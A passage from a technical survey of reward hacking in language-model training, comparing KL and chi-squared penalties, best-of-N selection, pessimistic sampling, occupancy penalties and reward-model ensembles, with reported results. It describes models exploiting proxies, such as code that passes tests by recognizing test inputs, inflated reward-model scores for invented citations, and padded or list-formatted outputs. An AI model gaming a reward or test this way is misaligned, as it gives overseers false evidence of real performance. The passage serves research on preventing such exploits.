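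*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, gives two practical reasons for dropping the KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference policy even with the penalty, and the developers thought the penalty didn't justify the compute needed to keep a second copy of the model running. They also loosened a separate limit on how much each update can raise the probability of an unlikely token, to encourage the model to explore rare but useful reasoning steps.

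*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes a more principled argument against the penalty, pointing out that its purpose is to keep the policy where a learned reward model is reliable. If a program can check the answer, there is no learned reward model to exploit, and the penalty may only hold back improvement. This argument is convincing for a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer. It is less convincing for code, because tests are still a proxy for whether a program works, and a program can pass them by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

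Training recipes published in 2026 differ on whether to include the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls it a key ingredient of training for reasoning, and *iGRPO* (2026), another method for mathematical reasoning, applies it at every token. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting with peer review, gives it a weight of 0.1 expressly to prevent over-optimization. The judge study omitted it by default because its researchers saw no benefit. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also leave it out of their objective, and use the measured divergence only to decide how much to distrust the reward model.

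Training methods that include a KL penalty may still not maximize the objective from which π* follows. GRPO originally added the penalty separately at each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* argues that this omits each token's effect on how far the rest of the response will depart from the reference policy. A correct calculation would include that later divergence in each token's penalty.

Some KL penalties measure distance from a recent version of the policy rather than from the reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term on tasks where reward arrives only at the end, but that term measured distance from the version that had generated the current batch of responses. Such a penalty stabilizes each update, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total, because the anchor moves along with the policy.

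### Does training stay close without a penalty?

Dropping the penalty might matter little if reinforcement learning stays near its starting point anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues present evidence that it stays closer than *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers supplied from outside. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

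At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. They also had a smaller KL divergence from the original model, and this divergence predicted how much a model forgot under either training method. In a small image-classification task, the researchers could work out which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

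The researchers traced the difference to *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from responses it has just produced. On the science questions, they compared two on-policy methods with two that used fixed data. In each pair, one method learned only from right answers and the other also learned from wrong ones. Both on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model than the fixed-data methods did. This makes sense because on-policy training can only reinforce responses that the model already produces with some frequency, while outside examples can train it toward responses it would rarely or never produce.

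They also prove a theorem for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the set of available policies meets certain conditions, on-policy training converges to the policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence among those that always succeed. They call this tendency *RL's Razor*.

Their experiments measured forgetting, not reward hacking, and the theorem compares only policies that already earn the maximum reward. If the reward is a flawed proxy, those are the policies with the maximum proxy reward, and even the one closest to the starting policy may be far from it and rely heavily on exploits. The main reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues and the default runs in the judge study both ended in reward hacking. Both were on-policy and had no penalty towards the starting policy. The theorem does not cover these runs because their rewards were graded. With a graded reward, a policy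 that always gives an honest response worth 8 can still gain by switching to an exploit that scores 9.

When the reward is 0 or 1, the theorem at least predicts how much hacking to expect. Suppose a reference policy writes programs for a coding task, and a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests. Of its programs, 9% solve the task honestly, 1% pass by recognizing the test inputs, and the rest fail. Among policies that always pass, the one closest to the reference keeps the same 9-to-1 ratio, so it is honest 90% of the time and cheats 10% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do exactly the same if the proxy scored both kinds of success equally.

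A KL penalty would not improve that proportion. The optimal policy π* multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, e^(1/β). A stronger penalty therefore makes the policy fail more often, but there is still one cheating success for every nine honest ones. On a harder task, where the reference policy finds an honest solution once in 10,000 attempts and still cheats once in 100, about 99% of the successes would be cheating, with or without the penalty.

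## Chi-squared penalties, coverage and the states a policy reaches

Unlike the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of a probability ratio, the *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average over π of π(y)/π_ref(y), minus 1

Suppose a behaviour appears in one of every million responses from the reference policy, and a new policy produces it 10% of the time while keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. The KL divergence is then about 1.06 nats, less than the 1.51 nats that a β of 1 produced in the flu example. The chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. However high the behaviour's proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not raise its probability above 0.0001, and best-of-1,000 could not raise it above about 0.001. The behaviour would need a proxy reward thousands of times higher to be worthwhile under a chi-squared penalty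 than under a KL penalty of the same weight.

Papers' definitions of the divergence differ by a factor of two. *Correlated Proxies* uses the formula above, while the work on best-of-N discussed next halves it, which would turn 10,000 into 5,000. A penalty weight of 1 on the halved divergence is equivalent to a weight of 0.5 on the full one. The divergences below are not halved.

### How far a reward model's errors can reach

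Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well any method can choose responses when it has only a reference policy and an imperfect reward model. They describe a policy's coverage by a coefficient C, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses. This is the chi-squared divergence plus 1, so a large C means poor coverage. They describe the reward model by ε², its average squared error on the reference policy's responses. For any policy,

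average error under π ≤ √(C · ε²)

The average error under π equals the average, under the reference policy, of the error times the probability ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average squared ratio is C and the average squared error is ε², so the average error under π is at most ε√C.

In the flu example, the reward model makes one mistake, a 5-point overestimate of a response with a probability of 1%, so ε² is 0.25. A policy that always cites the invented study has a C of 100, so the bound on its average error is 5 points, which equals its actual error. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a C of 10, a bound of 1.6 points and an actual error of 0.5 points.

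The inequality also covers some of the heavy-tailed errors that a KL penalty fails to control. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, then ε² is 3, and a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 has an average error of at most 2.4. If the chance is 1/t² instead, ε² is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can achieve. Choose an algorithm, allow it unlimited computation, and choose any C of at least 16 that some policy attains. There is then a true reward, a reward model with average squared error ε², and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C, such that the algorithm earns less than the comparison policy by at least

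¼ · √(C · ε²)

If the good behaviour makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses, a policy that always shows it has a C of 100. With ε at 0.1, no algorithm can then guarantee a loss below 0.25. If the good behaviour appears once in a million responses, ε would have to be 0.001 for the limit to stay at 0.25.

### Why best-of-N gets worse as N grows

Best-of-N can make no response more than N times as likely, so its C is at most N, and the inequality limits its average error to √(N · ε²). That limit grows with N. A small N, however, may not produce any good response to choose from. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

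R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second one increases. The increase is real, because for any N above a small constant there are cases in which best-of-N loses at least about √(N · ε²).

Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N cannot always reach the limit that applies to all algorithms. In the worst case, its loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the general limit shrinks in proportion to ε. With ε at 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, before constants. This happens because N controls both how widely the method searches and how strongly it selects, so widening the search also means selecting more strongly for errors.

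Best-of-N does much better when no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference policy. If the largest ratio of these probabilities is C∞, setting N to about C∞ · log(R/ε) brings the loss to √(C∞ · ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. But C∞ can be far larger than C, because one very rare response can determine the maximum while hardly affecting the average.

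### Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang and colleagues separate the two roles of N with an algorithm they call *Inference-Time Pessimism*. It approximates the policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the halved chi-squared divergence. That policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. The KL solution multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its score. Here the multiplier rises in a straight line above the threshold and is zero below it.

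For each prompt, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the λ at which max(0, (score − λ)/β) averages 1 over those responses. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
3. Draw up to N new responses. Accept each with a probability of (score − λ)/(R − λ), or zero if its score is below λ.
4. Return the first accepted response. If the algorithm accepts none, it returns one further draw without checking its score.

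With β at 0.31, the threshold in the flu example is 5. Vague reassurance and advice to see a doctor score 4 and 5, so the algorithm never accepts them. If 9 is the highest possible score, it accepts the clear correction 75% of the time and the invented study every time. Because the clear correction is nine times as common as the invented study, it makes up 87% of the final responses. The average true reward is about 7.5, compared with 7.6 for the quantilizer and 6.7 for the best possible KL penalty. β doesn't need to be tuned very precisely, since any value between 0.05 and 0.5 beats the best KL penalty.

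The algorithm needs on the order of R/β draws per prompt, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL solution in the same way takes on the order of e^(R/β) draws. If R/β is 20, chi-squared takes about 20 draws and KL about 485 million.

With the best β, about ε/√C, the algorithm's loss is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), which matches the general limit. For any fixed β, the algorithm's performance never falls below a certain level, even as N goes to infinity, so a designer can set N as high as the available compute allows. Choosing β remains difficult because ε and C both depend on the unknown true reward.

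To test the method, Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses to each prompt from school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of a multiple-choice benchmark (MMLU). They selected among these using four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. With Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy, the percentage changes in accuracy relative to that policy were:

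| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-8,192 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

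Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the difference exceeded the reported margins of error only on GSM8K with the smallest reward model. The setup also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used its best β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that these tasks suit best-of-N because each answer is either right or wrong. An ideal policy then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which makes C∞ equal to C. They expect a larger difference when graders also judge the quality of the reasoning.

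### A guarantee from correlation

The inequality above requires the reward model to be accurate in absolute terms on ordinary responses. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan assume only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated there. They argue that people choose proxies because of this correlation. Average speed seems a reasonable measure of traffic flow because, among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

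Their theorem concerns agents that act over many steps, so it compares *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that policies visit over time. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's occupancy measure, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation there. For any policy that visits only states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits,

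true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and χ² compares the two occupancy measures. The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it on the reference policy's behaviour. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r², and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much of it a new policy can collect.

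When a policy gives a single response, its occupancy measure is its distribution over responses. In the flu example, r is 0.91. The theorem guarantees that the quantilizer with q = 0.1 gains at least 1.95 points of true reward over the reference policy, and the actual gain is 2.94. For a policy that always cites the invented study, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.67 points, and the actual loss is 0.66.

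Maximizing the right-hand side amounts to maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy cannot have reward hacked in the sense of doing worse than the reference policy. This condition is demanding because no policy's proxy gain at a given divergence can exceed √χ², and the right-hand side is positive only if the gain is more than √(1 − r²) times that maximum. The gain must exceed 41% of the maximum when r is 0.91 and 95% when r is 0.3. *Correlated Proxies* proves that for every r between 0 and 1 there are cases where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is not positive for any policy.

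### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Language-model training usually penalizes a policy for giving actions different probabilities than a reference policy does. Over many steps, small differences in action can lead to very different states. In a simulated insulin pump, for example, if a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

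A simplified version of a construction in *Correlated Proxies* shows that a small change in action probabilities can substantially change how often a policy visits each state. An agent starts in a good state and at each step has a small chance of moving permanently to a bad one. This chance is 1% under the reference policy and 2% under a new policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of time in the good state falls from 50% to 34%, but the KL divergence between the action distributions averages only about 0.001 nats per step. If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, even a small proxy gain outweighs a penalty on this divergence.

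The paper proves that no formula for the action penalty solves this. For any penalty based on KL, chi-squared or a related divergence between action distributions, however it is scaled, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalized proxy but earns less true reward than the reference policy. This holds for any correlation between the proxy and the true reward short of a perfect one. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes one response to a prompt, but an agent that acts in an environment over many turns can run into the problem.

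An occupancy penalty is harder to compute, because there is no formula for how often a policy visits each state. The researchers train a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish states and actions visited by the current policy from those visited by the reference policy. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two policies visit a given state and action. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the proxy reward. It alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy.

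### Results in five environments

*Correlated Proxies* tests the penalties in five settings. In each one, training on the proxy alone produced reward hacking.

- **Traffic:** Some cars on a motorway and its on-ramp are under the agent's control. The proxy rewards average speed, and the true reward is based on commuting time. The hacking policy stops a car on the ramp, which lets motorway traffic flow freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.
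- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** The agent doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- **Language model:** A model with 1.4 billion parameters trains against a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters supplies the true reward.
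- **Tomatoes:** A robot in a grid world waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
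| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, the gain came almost entirely from penalizing states as well as actions. Neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while both state-action penalties came close to the policy trained on the true reward. Chi-squared was only slightly better than KL. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato task.

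For the language model, the main advantage of chi-squared was that it was easier to tune. The researchers tried nine weights for each divergence. The median true reward beat the reference policy at five chi-squared weights, which spanned a hundredfold range, but at only two KL weights. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses from the best version of each with the reference policy's, the chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs, while one KL run won only 12%.

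These results depend on using the true reward to choose the penalty weight, and the wrong weight could make the score much worse. In the glucose task, the state-action chi-squared policy scored −47.5 at a weight of 0.01, −113.3 at 0.05, and −164.0 at 0.0005, where the penalty was too weak. In principle, a stronger penalty should only bring the policy back towards the reference score of −72.6, so the poor result at 0.05 suggests a problem with the training or with the estimated visiting frequencies.

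### Do these penalties also block real improvements?

Like other forms of pessimism, a chi-squared penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour even when it is good. In the pandemic task, the policy trained with a state-action chi-squared penalty achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The best-performing penalty, a KL penalty on states alone, achieved about a fifth.

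Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) make this objection to Inference-Time Pessimism in *Best-of-Tails*. They find that its performance stops improving early as N grows, so it misses good responses that a larger search has found. They argue that the right amount of pessimism depends on how the reward model's scores are distributed for the prompt. They scale the scores from 0 to 1 and model the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). About 32% of responses score above 0.9 when κ is 2, compared with one in 100,000 when κ is 0.2.

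Hsu and colleagues call the distribution heavy-tailed when κ is large, meaning that many responses score near the top. (Kwa and colleagues used the term to mean that enormous errors were not exponentially rare.) In this case, Hsu and colleagues argue that a chi-squared penalty is better, because strong selection adds little reward and exposes the policy to the reward model's errors. When high scorers are rare, they favour the exponential weighting of a KL penalty, because the chi-squared penalty's linear weighting barely distinguishes the best response from a fairly good one.

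Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ for each prompt from the highest scores in the sample. It then uses κ to choose a penalty from a family of divergences with a parameter α, where α = 1 is KL and α = 2 is chi-squared. It sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, so a prompt with the median κ gets an α of 1.5. They tested it on the same three benchmarks as Huang and colleagues, and on human-preference data with a reward model as the judge. As N rose from 1 to 1,024, best-of-N eventually lost true reward in many settings and Inference-Time Pessimism levelled off. Best-of-Tails reached higher true reward than Inference-Time Pessimism without the decline seen in best-of-N.

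The comparison may make chi-squared pessimism look more conservative than it is. The rule as Hsu and colleagues write it multiplies each response's probability by a number proportional to its score. It omits the threshold λ, which rises as β falls and excludes low-scoring responses. In the flu example, weighting in proportion to the scores raises the average true reward only from 4.66 to 4.93, whereas the version with a threshold reaches 7.5. If the experiments used the rule as written, the missing threshold explains some of the early levelling-off.

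Best-of-Tails also uses only the scores to set how strongly it favours high-scoring responses. It favours them most when only a few responses stand out, and a prompt with one rare exploit produces the same pattern. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses: the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, the formula for α is a heuristic, and the method can go wrong when scores cluster in several groups.

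### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the pessimism but make the guarantee tighter. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. Measured in standard deviations as before, the worst-case gain is

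r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Any policy with a given proxy gain has a chi-squared divergence of at least the square of that gain. The formula subtracts this minimum and penalizes only the rest. In the flu example, the quantilizer's guaranteed improvement rises from 1.95 to 2.38 points. For the policy that always cites the invented study, the bound equals the actual loss of 0.66 points.

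Liu and colleagues ran their max-min method and ORPO in the same five environments. They chose r by the worst-case score, which does not require the true reward. Some of the extra caution had a price:

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
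| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |

In the traffic, tomato and language-model tasks, the max-min policy achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of ORPO's improvement. In the pandemic task, the max-min policy did better than the reference policy, while ORPO did worse.

In theory, the occupancy penalty is infinite for any state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. In the traffic runs, ORPO's policy still spent about 0.04% of its time on such pairs, because its discriminator had too little training to detect them. Training the discriminator for longer roughly halved that share, and the max-min policy spent no time on such pairs.

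Max-min training was itself sensitive to r. In the tomato task it scored 8.24 with r at 0.4, but 0.13 with r at 0.1 and 0.37 with r at 0.9. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score at 0.1 to excessive caution, but caution alone can't explain it, because keeping the reference policy would have scored 5.96. In their tomato runs, ORPO scored below 1 with penalty weights between 0.021 and 0.05, although *Correlated Proxies* reports 8.61 at 0.025 and 7.99 at 0.05. Both methods rely on estimated visit frequencies, so their results may depend heavily on how the discriminator is trained.

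A worst-case score of zero means doing as well as the reference policy. The max-min policy's worst case was −268 standard deviations in traffic, −63 in the pandemic task and −1.7 in the glucose task, and it was also below zero in the other two. A designer who required a positive worst-case score before deployment would have rejected all five policies, even though each was better than the reference policy by the true reward.

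Knowing more about the true reward can make the guarantee less severe. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. This version's worst case is 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task if the true reward uses only the proxy's features. It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they recalculated it with the features of the actual true reward, which include commuting time and political cost.

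## Penalizing responses the reward model is unsure about

Replacing each response's score r with r − λs, where s is the reward model's uncertainty about that score, could be more selective than a KL or chi-squared penalty, because a rare response isn't penalized if its score is reliable. But s is hard to measure. Visit counts don't work for long responses, and an ordinary reward model doesn't indicate how reliable its score is. The first attempts to estimate s for language models compared the scores of several reward models.

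### Disagreement between reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an *ensemble* of five reward models on the same comparisons. All five started from the same pretrained network. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The researchers tried three rules for combining the scores:

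- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the five.
- **Variance-penalized:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

The minimum of the reward models' scores overestimates a response only if every model does. The mean is not pessimistic, because one badly mistaken model can still raise it.

The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. With best-of-N, the gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance-penalized rule, even at N = 12,500, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy. The final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when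 they were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two pessimistic rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Eliminating the decline with a single reward model took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean of the five scores moved towards responses on which the models disagreed, as the theory predicts. The variance between the scores grew about 2.5-fold, but only by about 20% when the policy trained on the variance-penalized score.

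Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute needed by using a single network with three scoring layers, which reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models.

### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues presented their rules as heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one calculation. Treat the ensemble's scores as equally likely values of the reward. An imaginary adversary can move probability towards the low values, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from the original distribution. The adversary tries to make the average reward plus this payment as small as possible. The algebra is the same as for a KL-penalized policy with the sign of the reward reversed, so the adversary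 multiplies the probability of each value by exp(−r/β) and rescales. The resulting pessimistic score is

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the ensemble. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest value, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, one can expand it as

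mean − variance/(2β) + smaller terms that depend on the shape of the distribution

If the scores are normally distributed, the extra terms are exactly zero, so the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2β) equals the pessimistic score.

Suppose that in the flu example, five reward models all give the clear correction 8 points. Four of them give 9 points to the correction that cites an invented study, and the fifth gives it 1 point. The rules then score the invented study as follows:

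| β | Mean | Exact formula | Variance-penalized | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.8 | −5.4 | 1 |

Every rule ranks the clear correction first, but the mean does so only because the fifth model's score for the invented study is so low. If that score were 5 instead of 1, the invented study would have a mean of 8.2 and rank first. With β at 1, its score would be 6.5 under the exact formula, 6.6 under the variance-penalized rule and 5 under the minimum, so all three would still rank it below the correction.

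At a β of 0.5, the variance-penalized score in the table is below the lowest score that any model gave. No weighted average of the five scores could be that low. The rule assumes that scores follow a symmetric bell curve, but here four scores agree and one is far below them. The table divides the squared deviations by four, as Hahami and colleagues do. Coste and colleagues divide by five, which would change the 1.0 to 2.3. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance-penalized rule as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

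The formula also combines simply with the solution for a KL-penalized policy. With a single reward model, that solution multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β). If the pessimistic score uses the same β as the KL penalty, the multiplier becomes the harmonic mean of the five models' multipliers, which is dominated by the smallest one. Using the same β also removes the need to tune λ. However, Hahami and colleagues note that the two roles of β are distinct, and that a fixed λ works only if the variance is a well-calibrated measure of the real uncertainty. Researchers who tune λ may be unknowingly compensating for poor calibration.

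Probability theory doesn't require pessimism here. The same paper gives a Bayesian derivation of the formula with both minus signs removed. Uncertainty then raises a response's score, and the invented study gets 8.8 at a β of 1. The pessimistic version makes sense because an optimizer searches for responses that the reward model overestimates.

### Mistakes that the whole ensemble shares

Now suppose all five models give the invented study 9 points. The mean and minimum are both 9 and the variance is zero, so the exact formula gives 9 at every β. The invented study scores higher than the clear correction under every rule, because the ensemble measures disagreement between models and here all five make the same mistake.

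In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how often this happens with human preference data. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and writing summaries that are consistent with a news article.

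On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed on the responses that optimization selects. On the first two tasks, two models from different pretraining runs differed more than half the time on which of 16 responses they scored highest. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more and tended to overrate each other's choices. An ensemble like that of Coste and colleagues, whose members share a pretrained network, is therefore less varied than it could be. This concern is greater for an ensemble made of several scoring layers on one network.

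Varying the pretraining helped modestly. In best-of-N selection on the Reddit task, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to select it. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% with one whose members did not. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which was usually the best or close to the best way to combine scores. Taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

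Reinforcement learning still produced responses that the whole ensemble overrated. On the conversation task, the share of responses in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied far more from the original post. When the researchers trained for factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

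These exploits seem to have different causes. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and training amplified that preference. But lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so the models' bias toward lists probably came from how they generalized. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same direction. If so, disagreement among members is least informative about the most unfamiliar responses, the ones pessimism is meant to catch.

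The more favourable results of Coste and colleagues may be partly due to their simulated annotators. They flipped labels at random, so the errors had no shared pattern for the five models to learn. Human errors can be systematic, and so can a network's errors in generalizing from them. The choice of evaluator also mattered, since Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they judged the results with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, than with a reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble.

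### Caution: penalizing atypical responses

*Caution*, the method of Yu and colleagues, detects unfamiliar responses directly and needs only one reward model. In reinforcement learning, designers sometimes encourage exploration by giving an agent a bonus for reaching states on which a small network makes poor predictions, since poor predictions are a sign of novelty. Caution adapts this idea by penalizing responses on which the network makes poor predictions.

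The method passes a response through the frozen reward model and records the activations after a middle layer, the tenth in the main experiments. A second, simpler network learns to reproduce these activations from the same text. It trains on up to 5,000 responses that the language model gave to ordinary prompts, and these don't need to be labelled as right or wrong. The second network becomes accurate on typical responses but tends to fail on unusual ones, so its squared error serves as the uncertainty s.

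Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small open reward model, OASST. They trained the second network only on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then used it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each method chose among 512 responses, with the best result at any N in brackets.

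| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Caution alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Both | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K, adding caution to the reward model raised accuracy by almost ten points at N = 512. Caution alone, which ignores the reward model's score and returns the response whose activations are easiest to predict, did nearly as well, so the score contributed less than a point.

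On the other two benchmarks, the score did harm. On BIG-Bench Hard, combining it with caution halved the accuracy achieved by caution alone. When responses were chosen by the reward model's score alone, accuracy there fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N increased. A score unrelated to correctness would have given the same accuracy at every N, so the very highest scores must have gone mostly to responses that failed. Yu and colleagues suggest that on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model relied on superficial signs of quality, such as a detailed step-by-step layout. Subtracting a penalty can't repair such a ranking, and the designer would do better to discard the score. But the designer could find this out only by checking the answers, which means measuring the true reward.

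Part of the gain may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after a row of hash signs, and the researchers observe that many responses contained the right answer but not in this format. Caution filters such responses out because they look atypical. In one example, the reward model ranked a long response first out of 1,000 although it contained an arithmetic mistake and lacked the required format, and Caution moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted response rose from 976th place to first. These examples show that Caution can reject an exploit, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from better formatting.

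The second network must also not predict too accurately. A more elaborate version roughly halved the prediction error, but final accuracy was one to four points lower than with the simpler versions, apparently because the elaborate network could also predict the activations for unusual responses. The activations must also come from the reward model. When the researchers instead used a randomly initialized network as the target, which is common in exploration, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%.

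Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. They represent each response as a list of normally distributed features and divide the directions of variation into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The true reward depends only on the familiar directions, which the proxy scores perfectly, but the proxy also gives weight to the unfamiliar ones. If the two parts of the proxy vary equally, best-of-N achieves only about 71% of the best possible true reward, whatever N is. With a suitable penalty on the unfamiliar part, the shortfall stays below a fixed limit while the best possible reward keeps growing with N, so the share achieved with caution approaches 100%.

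The proof depends on the proxy being exact in the familiar directions, so it does not cover in-distribution exploits.

### A floor under the value of unsupported tokens

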